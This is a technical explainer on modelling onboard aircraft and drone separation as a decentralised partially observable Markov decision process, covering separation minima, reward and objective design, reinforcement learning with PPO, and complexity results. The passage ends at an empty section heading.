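# Decentralised partially observable decision processes for aircraft separation: local observations, individual rewards and the shared objective

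## Aircraft separation and the basics of sequential decision-making

Aircraft separation means keeping aircraft far enough apart that the risk of collision stays acceptably low. For airliners, controllers on the ground do most of this work. They watch the traffic on radar and other surveillance displays and tell pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Researchers who expect much denser traffic of drones and air taxis have proposed moving this work on board, so that each aircraft chooses its own manoeuvres. This problem can be modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents act on separate partial observations to maximise one common expected return. Most of the ideas in this model already appear when one aircraft meets another.

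### Who keeps aircraft apart today

In its 2003 operational concept, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divided conflict management into three layers. Strategic conflict management takes place mostly before departure and uses routes, schedules and limits on demand. Separation provision is the tactical work of detecting that two aircraft are going to come too close, choosing a manoeuvre, having it flown and monitoring the result. Collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed, using the onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) or the newer ACAS X. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes ACAS X as issuing coordinated advisories to climb or descend.

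ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that separation provision must reach its required level of safety without any allowance for collision avoidance equipment, which is the last safety layer. A new separation method, learned or not, therefore cannot rely on TCAS to make up for its failures.

A separation minimum is the smallest distance between two aircraft that keeps the risk of collision acceptable. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than this minimum. A conflict is a loss of separation predicted to occur within some look-ahead time if neither aircraft manoeuvres, so a good system may detect many conflicts but have very few losses of separation. The aircraft making the decision is the ownship, and any other aircraft it takes into account is an intruder.

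### How far apart is far enough

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires controllers to keep most en-route aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart. The minimum is commonly 3 nautical miles near airports, and 2.5 on final approach under certain conditions. Controllers can instead separate aircraft vertically, typically by 1,000 feet according to the magazine *Flying*, so that one airliner may pass directly over another.

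A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer encounter and counts as a safety failure. For incident reports, the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines an NMAC as an encounter in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could collide, or in which a crew member reports a collision hazard. Simulations need a purely geometric definition, and the usual one, according to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), is a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. This lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

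The survey puts the probability that an NMAC is a collision below 0.1. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis (UAM stands for urban air mobility), estimated it at about 0.005. The study simulated traffic in which nobody intervened and counted aircraft as colliding if they came within 10 metres of each other horizontally.

The NMAC dimensions are poorly suited to small drones. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), they are based on about 4,500 near misses from 1968, with distances estimated by the pilots. For two drones with one-metre wingspans, this volume overstates the danger and so understates how many drones an airspace can hold. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) compares the conventional figures with much smaller ones proposed for cities. It also uses a wider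 "well-clear" volume that other aircraft should stay out of. With the conventional figures, a drone that comes within 600 metres horizontally and 75 metres vertically has about a 10 per cent chance of then entering the NMAC-sized volume.

| Threshold | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Radar minimum, en route | 9,260 m (5 nautical miles) | usually 305 m (1,000 feet) |
| Radar minimum near airports | 5,556 m (3 nautical miles) | usually 305 m (1,000 feet) |
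| Well clear, conventional | from 600 m | 75–90 m |
| NMAC, conventional | 150 m (500 feet) | 30 m (100 feet) |
| Collision in the air-taxi study | 10 m | none given |
| Well clear, proposed for urban drones | 6 m | 7.3 m |
| Collision volume, proposed for urban drones | 3 m | 3.7 m |

The en-route minimum is roughly 1,500 times the well-clear distance proposed for urban drones, which is itself shorter than the distance that counts as a collision in the air-taxi study. A count of losses of separation therefore means little without knowing the threshold. The threshold can't be inferred from the type of aircraft either, since Aziz and Wei study air taxis but use a default minimum of 5 nautical miles, the airliner figure.

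### Why aircraft might separate themselves

In 2022 the FAA acknowledged in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Concepts and Engineering* that the existing air traffic system "cannot cost-effectively scale" to the drone flights it expected. Under UTM, drone operators manage their own flights using commercial data services, within FAA rules. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, go further and move tactical decisions on board the aircraft. Their starting point is that the number of aircraft a human controller can keep in mind limits the capacity of a sector (the block of airspace that a controller handles).

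That limit is an argument for automation, but not by itself for onboard automation. Tools such as NASA's Autoresolver, built to assist controllers, already try one candidate trajectory after another until one satisfies every condition. The case for decentralisation rests more on uncertainty. If a central planner assigns each aircraft a time slot at a crossing, one aircraft that misses its slot can disrupt the sequence, whereas an onboard system can respond to the actual traffic. ICAO's concept already called this arrangement self-separation. It required that, before separation provision begins, it be clear who is responsible for separating the aircraft from each hazard, though that party may delegate the role.

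An aircraft that maintains its own separation from other aircraft has to know where they are. Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) equipment transmits an aircraft's identity, satellite-derived position, altitude and velocity about once a second. Remote ID transmits a drone's identity, position, altitude and velocity, along with the location of its control station or take-off point.

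The FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would require drones to broadcast Remote ID and yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast ADS-B, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Drones would not transmit ADS-B, and UTM would only be used to separate drones from each other, according to an analysis in General Aviation News (2025). Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. The final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

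### One aircraft with a full view

Suppose the ownship flies a fixed route that an intruder will cross a few minutes ahead. Every few seconds, the ownship picks a speed. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this sequence of choices with five components. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) write them as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$ in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*.

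The state $s \in \mathcal{S}$ contains all the present information needed to predict the future. Here it includes the positions and velocities of both aircraft. Velocities are needed because an intruder at a given point could be flying towards the route or away from it. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, knowing the past does not improve the prediction.

The ownship chooses an action $a$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$. Aziz and Wei allow three actions: speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots, or make no change. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, which is uncertain because of wind and because the intruder may act unexpectedly. The reward function $R$ gives a number $r$ at each time step. In Aziz and Wei's design, the reward is positive near the desired speed when no conflict is predicted, becomes a growing penalty as a predicted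 loss of separation gets closer, and drops to −100 in an NMAC.

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Adding up the rewards with their discounts gives the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, is the expected return from that state when following the policy. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

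The discount factor $\gamma$ can change which manoeuvre is best. Suppose that slowing down incurs a penalty of 1 point now and removes all danger, while holding speed incurs no penalty now but has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an NMAC, with a penalty of 100 points, ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected value of holding speed is $-100 \times 0.05 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about −4.5, so the best policy slows down. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it is about −0.5, so the best policy holds speed.

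### One aircraft with a partial view

Now suppose the intruder is approaching a waypoint where it will either fly straight on, harmlessly, or turn across the ownship's path. The intruder's flight plan is part of the state, since it affects what happens next, but the ownship cannot observe it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

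A single observation is now a poor basis for a decision. Suppose the ownship initially gives equal probability to the intruder turning and flying straight. It then receives a position report that suggests a turn. Such a report has probability 0.6 if the intruder is turning and, because of measurement error, 0.2 if it is not. The report raises the probability of a turn from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second such report with an independent error raises it to 0.9. If the ownship used only the latest report, its estimate would still be 0.75 after the second.

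So the policy needs memory. It can use the whole history of observations and actions, or it can condense that history into a belief $b$, a probability for every possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The sum predicts where things will have moved, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with what the ownship has just observed. For a single agent the belief loses nothing that matters to the decision. It also explains why a good policy may slow down merely to gain time for another report.

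Whether a study's problem is an MDP or a POMDP depends partly on the modellers' assumptions. Aziz and Wei call their problem fully observable because they assume accurate ADS-B and error-free communication. However, their ownship receives an intruder's relative position and velocity but not its desired speed, which influences what the intruder will do next, so the ownship's view is still partial in that respect.

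### Learning a policy from simulated traffic

Nobody can write down the transition function of a busy sector in a usable form. Reinforcement learning instead finds a policy by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy according to the rewards that follow. Brittain and colleagues trained their policy in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator from TU Delft. The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes in a description of the traffic and outputs a probability for each speed advisory.

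The policy gradient is the direction in which to change those weights so that the expected return $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\right]$$

The first factor points towards weights that make the chosen action more probable. The second, the advantage $A_t$, measures how much better that action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Better-than-average actions become more frequent and worse ones rarer. Training has to estimate the advantage, and the simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

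$$A_t \approx r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the ownship is in a state worth −4, loses 1 point for slowing down and arrives in a state worth 0, the advantage of slowing down is $-1 + 0 - (-4) = 3$. A second learned estimate, the critic, provides the state values. Brittain and colleagues blend this one-step estimate of the advantage with estimates over more steps, which rely more on the rewards received and less on the critic, which may be wrong.

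A large step along the gradient can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Brittain and colleagues adapted, guards against this. It compares the probability of the chosen action under the new weights with that under the old ones, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\zeta_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\zeta_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \zeta_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

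The clip function holds the ratio $\zeta_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy chose a good action 30 per cent of the time, raising that probability to 36 per cent improves the score, but raising it further adds nothing in that update.

### Many aircraft and one network

When many aircraft learn at once, the simplest approach is for each to learn independently and treat the others as part of its environment. Brittain and colleagues explain that this often fails because the other aircraft keep revising their policies, which changes the environment, so what worked before may stop working.

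Their remedy combines parameter sharing with centralised training and decentralised execution. With parameter sharing, all aircraft use the same neural network, but each feeds it its own observation. Two aircraft can still act differently because they see different traffic, and adding more aircraft provides more experience without adding weights to train. During centralised training, the training program pools the experience of all aircraft. Execution is decentralised because each aircraft in flight decides from its own observation. A simulator places no limit on communication and only the policy has to go on board, so the critic can even use information that no aircraft will have in flight.

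"Decentralised" here means that each aircraft makes its own decisions, whether it observes much of the traffic or only a little. Brittain and colleagues, for example, give each aircraft information about all the others in the sector. A network shared by the aircraft can be trained with either a separate reward for each aircraft or a single reward for all the traffic.

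## The formal model, element by element

A Dec-POMDP extends the single-aircraft POMDP by giving every aircraft its own actions and its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for teams whose members cannot communicate cheaply, such as two robots pushing a box together. With a discount factor and a random starting state added, the model is the tuple

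$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, P, R, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, O, b_0, \gamma, T \rangle.$$

### Filling the slots for a traffic sector

The agents $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, n\}$ are the aircraft. The state $s \in \mathcal{S}$ must contain everything that affects the future of the traffic, and $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, describe each drone by its position, heading, speed, remaining distance and previous action. The current speed already reflects the previous action, but some rewards depend on the action itself. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulate two delivery fleets near Dallas and penalise a drone for choosing an action different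 from its previous one. This penalty is a function of state and action only if the state includes the previous action.

Arrivals raise a similar issue. In the simulations of Zongo and colleagues, drones enter each route at random, as a Poisson process, but at least 30 seconds apart. Because of this minimum gap, the chance of a new arrival depends on the time since the last one, unlike in a pure Poisson process. Strictly speaking, the state must therefore include that time for each route.

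Each aircraft $i$ chooses an action from its own set $\mathcal{A}_i$, which in many studies is slow down, hold speed or accelerate. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) instead let each aircraft choose a turn rate and an acceleration from continuous ranges. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ collects the simultaneous choices of all aircraft. With three options each, ten aircraft have 59,049 possible joint actions.

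The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ takes the joint action as its input. In Zongo and colleagues, each drone is a point that moves according to

$$x' = x + \left[(v+u)\cos\psi + w_E\right]\Delta t, \qquad y' = y + \left[(v+u)\sin\psi + w_N\right]\Delta t, \qquad v' = v + u,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $u$ the chosen change of speed, $\psi$ its heading, $w_E$ and $w_N$ the wind towards the east and north, and $\Delta t$ one second. The heading changes only at waypoints. The transition function for the whole sector combines these movements with the random arrivals.

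After the move, aircraft $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ from its set $\mathcal{O}_i$. The observation function $O(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid s', a)$ gives the joint probability of all the observations. It need not be a product of separate probabilities because, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observation errors are often correlated. For example, if a drone's GPS position is wrong, the drone misjudges its own location and broadcasts the same error to every neighbour.

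The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives one number that all the aircraft receive, for example −1 for every pair of aircraft in an NMAC.

The last two elements are the discount factor $\gamma$ and the horizon $T$, the number of steps in an episode. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes both in the definition but notes that a problem typically uses only one. Air traffic studies often use both. Because discounting applies at every step, its effect depends on how long a step lasts. Aziz and Wei use $\gamma = 0.99$ with one-second steps, so an event five minutes ahead has about 5 per cent of its full weight. With the three-second steps of Sharifi and colleagues, the same $\gamma$ would give that event 37 per cent. Their 18-minute horizon contains 360 steps.

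A solution is a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. Each local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ chooses an action based on the aircraft's own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. A belief about the traffic cannot replace this history as it could for a single agent, because the other aircraft's next actions depend on observations the ownship has not seen.

### One time step

Suppose two drones, A and B, approach a crossing at right angles in still air. Each is 300 metres from the crossing and flying at 20 m/s, so they are on course to collide in 15 seconds. The step size, thresholds and distance penalties below come from Zongo and colleagues.

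Both drones receive their observations and choose their actions at the same moment, neither knowing what the other will do. A slows down by 2.57 m/s (5 knots) and B holds its speed. One second later, A is 282.6 metres from the crossing and B is 280 metres from it. They are now 398 metres apart, compared with 396 if A had held its speed.

The simulator then computes the rewards. The proximity penalty rises from zero at 500 metres to 0.08 just outside 100 metres, and at 100 metres an NMAC adds a further penalty of 1. At 398 metres each drone receives −0.0204. If A receives another penalty of 0.001 for changing speed, its individual reward is −0.0214, while B's remains −0.0204. A strict Dec-POMDP would give both drones the same reward, such as the total, −0.0419.

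Finally, each drone receives a new observation, which may be wrong. In this study, GPS corruption can shift a reported position by up to 60 metres along each axis. The reward always uses the true positions, because these determine whether drones collide. The simulator provides them during training, and the trained policy doesn't need a reward in flight.

If B keeps holding, A must slow down in four consecutive steps to pass B at about 125 metres. Three steps give a separation of only 92 metres, which is an NMAC. If B accelerates while A slows down, two steps are enough. If B slows down by the same amounts as A, the drones still reach the crossing together. The value of A's action depends on what B does, which is why both $P$ and $R$ are functions of the joint action.

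### Aircraft that come and go

The tuple fixes the number of agents, but aircraft enter and leave a sector. Aziz and Wei handle this with a set $\mathcal{N}_{\max}$ of all aircraft that could appear and a subset $\mathcal{N}_t$ of those active at time $t$. Only active aircraft observe, act and receive rewards, and the transition function determines which aircraft are active next.

Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026), in *TANDEM*, present a formal version, the open Dec-POMDP. It merges the transition and observation functions into a single function

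$$\phi(s', o', I' \mid a, s, I),$$

the joint probability of the next state, the next observations and the next active set $I'$, given the present state, active set and joint action. They apply an extension of it to firefighting, where an agent has to leave when it runs out of suppressant.

An ordinary Dec-POMDP can also represent a changing population by using absorbing states. An agent that terminates early moves to a state where its actions have no effect and stays there until the episode ends. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) show that this restores the standard model, but they advise against it in practice because a fully connected critic needs inputs for the largest possible number of agents, most of which may be placeholders. In a toy test, the researchers trained networks to average up to ten numbers,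 with a fixed value filling the empty slots. The fully connected network learned more slowly as the number of empty slots grew. An attention network, which processes only the entries present, performed better.

*Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a changing population of agents and assumes that arrivals and departures are independent of the agents' policies. In air traffic, this is a fair approximation for arrivals into a sector, at least while congestion does not delay take-offs. It is false for departures from the sector, because an aircraft that slows down leaves later, and because an NMAC removes aircraft in most of these simulations.

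Sharifi and colleagues remove a drone in three situations:

- when it comes within 100 metres of another drone, in which case both disappear and the penalty is 1;
- when it comes within 50 metres of its destination, which earns a bonus of 0.1;
- when it reaches the time limit, with a penalty of 1.

Aziz and Wei also remove aircraft after an NMAC. Their time limit is the expected flight time plus 20 minutes, an allowance based on battery capacity. In their tests on randomly generated routes, they also let an aircraft leave early if it has lost separation and can slow to a stop. This avoids deadlock, but the removed aircraft no longer adds to the measured time in loss of separation.

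### From individual returns to a shared objective

Aziz and Wei define the return of aircraft $i$, and the shared objective as the mean over all possible aircraft:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t^{(i)}\right], \qquad J(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_{\max}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_{\max}} J_i(\pi).$$

Here $r_t^{(i)}$ is the individual reward of aircraft $i$ at time $t$, which is zero when the aircraft is absent.

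Giving an aircraft zero reward after removal can make an NMAC the better option, because removal ends all further penalties. In the simulation of Sharifi and colleagues, a drone stuck 150 metres from another receives a penalty of 0.0875 for each three-second step. After 13 steps, or 39 seconds, it has lost more than it would have lost in an NMAC, even counting the bonus for arriving afterwards. Ignoring discounting, a drone that could not widen the gap for that long would get a higher return by closing in on the other drone and being removed. Usually it can widen the gap, which is then the better choice, but the NMAC penalty still has to be large compared with all the penalties an aircraft avoids by being removed.

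Aziz and Wei's reward formula has less of this problem, because an NMAC also ends the rewards that an aircraft receives for flying near the desired speed. Arriving ends them too, so the formula gives an aircraft some reason to linger just short of its destination. The lower reward for flying slowly and the time limit both restrict what it could gain by lingering.

Removing two aircraft after an NMAC also makes separation easier for those that remain in the simulated sector. The shared objective includes this benefit, although a real collision would be unlikely to make the airspace easier to use. With a team reward, a removed aircraft's return would keep changing with what happens to the remaining aircraft, whereas $J_i$ stops at removal.

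The formula for $J_i$ is also odd in that it discounts from the start of the episode for every aircraft, including those that enter later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one-second steps, an aircraft that enters after ten minutes starts with a factor of $0.99^{600}$, or 0.0024, so an NMAC penalty of 100 points at that moment would count as 0.24. Training does not neglect late arrivals to this extent, because the advantage estimates in PPO discount from the current step. Replacing $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma^{t - t_i}$, where $t_i$ is the time at which aircraft $i$ enters, would bring the definition closer to practice.

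Using a mean instead of a sum doesn't change the best policy if the divisor is a constant such as $|\mathcal{N}_{\max}|$, because this only rescales the objective. Dividing by the number of aircraft present can change the best policy. Suppose two aircraft lose 1 point each in a given second while eight others fly undisturbed. The total is −2 and the mean is −0.2. If the eight had already left the sector, the total would still be −2 but the mean would be −1. A policy trained on that mean could raise its score by keeping undisturbed aircraft in the sector longer.

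Taking the mean over the aircraft in each episode also gives an NMAC less weight when there are more aircraft. If an NMAC takes 100 points from each of two aircraft, it lowers the mean by 100 in an episode with two aircraft, but only by 10 in an episode with twenty. Aziz and Wei train with 1 to 20 aircraft, so a mean would have affected their training this way, but they divide by a constant, which gives the NMAC the same weight in both cases.

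### When individual rewards make a Dec-POMDP

In a strict Dec-POMDP, all agents receive the same reward: $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$, as the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes it. If each aircraft has its own reward, the same tuple describes a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent may pursue its own return. The designer can turn this game back into a Dec-POMDP by declaring the sum or mean of the returns to be the objective. Exchanging the order of the sums in $J$ shows why:

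$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bar{R}_t\right], \qquad \bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_{\max}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_t} r_t^{(i)}.$$

The individual rewards are now ingredients of one common reward $\bar{R}_t$. Nothing in the simulator has to change, only the definition of success.

Without that declaration, the agents' rewards may not align, and *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) explains that an optimal joint policy is then not always well defined. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy.

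Suppose one of two aircraft, A and B, has to slow down. A would lose 3 points by slowing down, and B would lose 1. If both hold their speed or both slow down, there is a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and each loses another 100 points. Under the shared objective, the only optimal solution is for B to slow down while A holds, for a total of −1. In the stochastic game, where each aircraft maximises its own reward, A slowing down while B holds is also an equilibrium, with a total of −3. Neither aircraft would gain by switching, because A would lose 100 points instead of 3 if it held, and B would lose 101 instead of 0 if it slowed down too.

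A common reward does not remove the inferior equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán proves that every optimal joint policy of a Dec-POMDP is an equilibrium, but that not every equilibrium is optimal. If A and B both received the total, neither could improve on −3 by changing its action alone. The common reward therefore determines which joint policy is best, but learning may still end up with a worse one.

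Rewards are one of two properties that distinguish the related models. The other is how much the observations reveal about the state.

| Model | Rewards | One aircraft's observation determines the state | All observations together determine the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic game | one per aircraft | yes | yes |
| Partially observable stochastic game | one per aircraft | not in general | not in general |
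| Dec-MDP | common | not in general | yes |
| Dec-POMDP | common | not in general | not in general |

A decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP in which the combined observations of all the aircraft determine the state exactly. Exact position reports would provide much of the state, but the condition fails if there is any GPS error that pooling cannot correct, or if anything relevant, such as the wind ahead, is not observed by any aircraft.

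### Five labels for one task

The studies of aircraft separation use these terms loosely. Two further examples are *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026) and *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (Murthy, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025). The first extends the earlier corridor study to networks with merges and splits, and the second has air taxis take turns at crossings. All five studies in the table concern aircraft that act on their own observations and have to stay apart.

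| Study | Label | Rewards and objective | Under the strict definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and Wei | fully observable multi-agent MDP, general-sum | one reward per aircraft; maximise the mean return | Dec-POMDP with the mean as common reward |
| Aloor and Balakrishnan | Dec-POMDP | joint reward function, but a reward computed for each aircraft | Dec-POMDP only if the joint reward combines the individual ones |
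| Aloor and colleagues | Dec-POMDP | "shared reward signal", with terms described per aircraft | Dec-POMDP only if all aircraft receive the same number |
| Murthy and colleagues | dec-MDP | a vector of rewards; each aircraft maximises its own | partially observable stochastic game |
| Zongo and colleagues | MDP with adversarially corrupted observations | the ownship's reward; maximise its worst-case return | partially observable stochastic game with an added adversary |

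In a general-sum game, the individual rewards can be related in any way, so there is no built-in team objective. Aziz and Wei create one by choosing to maximise the average. They give the general-sum setting as their reason, but it does not imply that choice. Their formula for $J$ is still the clearest statement of a shared objective among the five.

Their term "fully observable" is harder to defend, because even the pooled observations of all aircraft would not reveal the whole state. Each aircraft receives its own speed and the absolute difference from its desired speed. If it is flying at 90 knots and the difference is 20, its desired speed could be either 70 or 110 knots. It could find out which by changing speed and checking whether the difference shrinks, but that requires memory, and their policy uses only the current observation.

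The dec-MDP of Murthy and colleagues departs from the strict definition by giving each aircraft a separate reward and by not requiring the pooled observations to determine the joint state. The observations would determine it if each aircraft observed its own state exactly, because the joint state consists of the individual states. This loose use of the term matters little here because the study does not train a policy. It uses turn-taking rules from computer networks and operating systems, which depend on which aircraft block which others rather than on an optimal return.

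In the two corridor studies, the reward is difficult to match to the Dec-POMDP model. Aloor and Balakrishnan write a joint reward function $R(s, A)$, where $A$ is the joint action, as a Dec-POMDP requires. They then compute a reward for each aircraft from its own spacing, its progress through the corridor and its arrival, but don't state how these rewards make up $R$. In the network study, "shared" could mean that all aircraft receive the same number or that they all use the same formula. The terms concern one aircraft's spacing, alignment and progress, which suggests the same formula. The difference affects the training signal. If two aircraft lose separation at one merge, an aircraft at a distant merge receives the penalty only if all aircraft receive the same number. The Dec-POMDP label is accurate for both studies in that each aircraft sees only part of the traffic.

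Zongo and colleagues describe the problem from the viewpoint of one ownship and treat the choices of all other drones as part of the transition function. This treatment is exact only while the other drones' policies stay fixed, and training keeps changing them. The "true state" covers only the ownship and at most five intruders within 500 metres, but a drone outside that set can still affect what happens next. However, this formulation separates the true state from the observation more carefully than the other four do.

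A single operator can easily turn a stochastic game into a Dec-POMDP by making the fleet's mean return the shared objective. Sharifi and colleagues simulate two companies that train their policies separately and keep them private. They ask whether the fleets reach an equilibrium, which is the appropriate question when nobody has the authority to combine the two companies' returns into one objective.

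## How hard the model is to solve, and which features of air traffic make it easier

A shared objective defines the best joint policy, but computing that policy is much harder than solving a POMDP for one aircraft. This is because each aircraft acts only on its own observations, while its best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have observed.

### The cost of deciding separately

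Suppose two drones, A and B, approach a crossing, and each is equally likely to be slightly ahead. The team loses 1 point if only the drone behind slows down, 3 points if only the drone ahead does, and 100 points if both slow down or both hold speed. Each drone has a sensor that indicates whether it is ahead or behind. Each sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

A central controller would lose 1 point if it had the true order, and 1.2 points on average if it had only the two sensor readings. The readings contradict each other 18 per cent of the time, and the controller then has to guess which drone should slow down, but it never gives both drones the same instruction.

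If the drones can't communicate and each follows its own sensor, contradictory readings lead to an NMAC and the average loss is 18.84 points. Their best policy is to ignore their sensors and agree beforehand that A always slows down, which gives an average loss of 2 points. Partial observation therefore adds 0.2 points to the average loss, and decentralisation adds another 0.8.

Over several decisions, A and B also affect each other's observations through their actions. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, call this the silent coordination problem. A therefore needs a probability for every history B might have, as well as a belief about the traffic. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, point out that agents may also have to signal to each other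 through their actions. For example, A might brake earlier than necessary so that B notices.

### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy for one aircraft is a tree with an action at every node and a branch for every possible observation. With 10 possible observations and three decisions, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 nodes. With 3 actions to choose from at each node, there are $3^{111}$ policies, or about $10^{53}$. Two aircraft have the square of that number of joint policies, about $10^{106}$. In general, $n$ aircraft with $T$ decisions each have

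$$\left(|\mathcal{A}|^{\frac{|\mathcal{O}|^T - 1}{|\mathcal{O}| - 1}}\right)^n$$

joint policies, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of actions and observations per aircraft. The number of decisions appears in an exponent of an exponent. A fourth decision raises the count for a single aircraft from $10^{53}$ to about $10^{530}$.

A single aircraft in a POMDP has just as many policies, so this count alone doesn't explain why decentralisation is hard. A POMDP solver can treat each history separately, because the best action after one sequence of observations doesn't depend on what the policy would do after another. With two aircraft, A's action after a given history has to suit every history B might have had, and B's actions after those histories have to suit A's other possible histories. A solver therefore can't choose any of these actions separately.

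### The complexity theorems

Bernstein and colleagues ask whether any joint policy has an expected return of at least a given value. They prove that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

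No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that this may mean doubly exponential time in practice. The same question is P-complete for an MDP, so it can be solved in polynomial time. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, though the running time may still be exponential.

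The proof uses a puzzle about covering an enormous square board with tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The board's width is written in binary, so one more digit doubles the width. In the decentralised version, two agents each learn one random position on the board and name a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same position, or if their positions are adjacent and the rules forbid their tiles from being neighbours. To be sure of losing no points, they have to agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole board that follows the rules.

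The theorem also covers Dec-MDPs, in which the pooled observations reveal the state exactly. Better sensors therefore do not generally remove the difficulty if the aircraft can't pool what they observe.

Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't make the model easier to solve in general either. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, model agents as parties whom a verifier questions separately before comparing their answers. They prove complexity bounds that still hold when an approximate solution is enough.

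With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. This is true even of a POMDP. Discounting lets a solver cut the horizon short if a small error is acceptable. Under a formula from Peralez and colleagues, a solver with $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of magnitude at most 100 points and an allowed error of 1 point would have to plan 917 steps ahead.

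All these theorems concern the hardest problems that fit the definition. In the tiling puzzle, any pair of neighbouring positions may expose a mistake, whereas most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, and a slightly different position usually requires the same manoeuvre. The theorems also concern finding the best policy, but a safe one, such as A always slowing down, may be easy to find. They don't show that realistic traffic is easy to solve, or how often dense traffic produces a hard case.

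### Sharing observations

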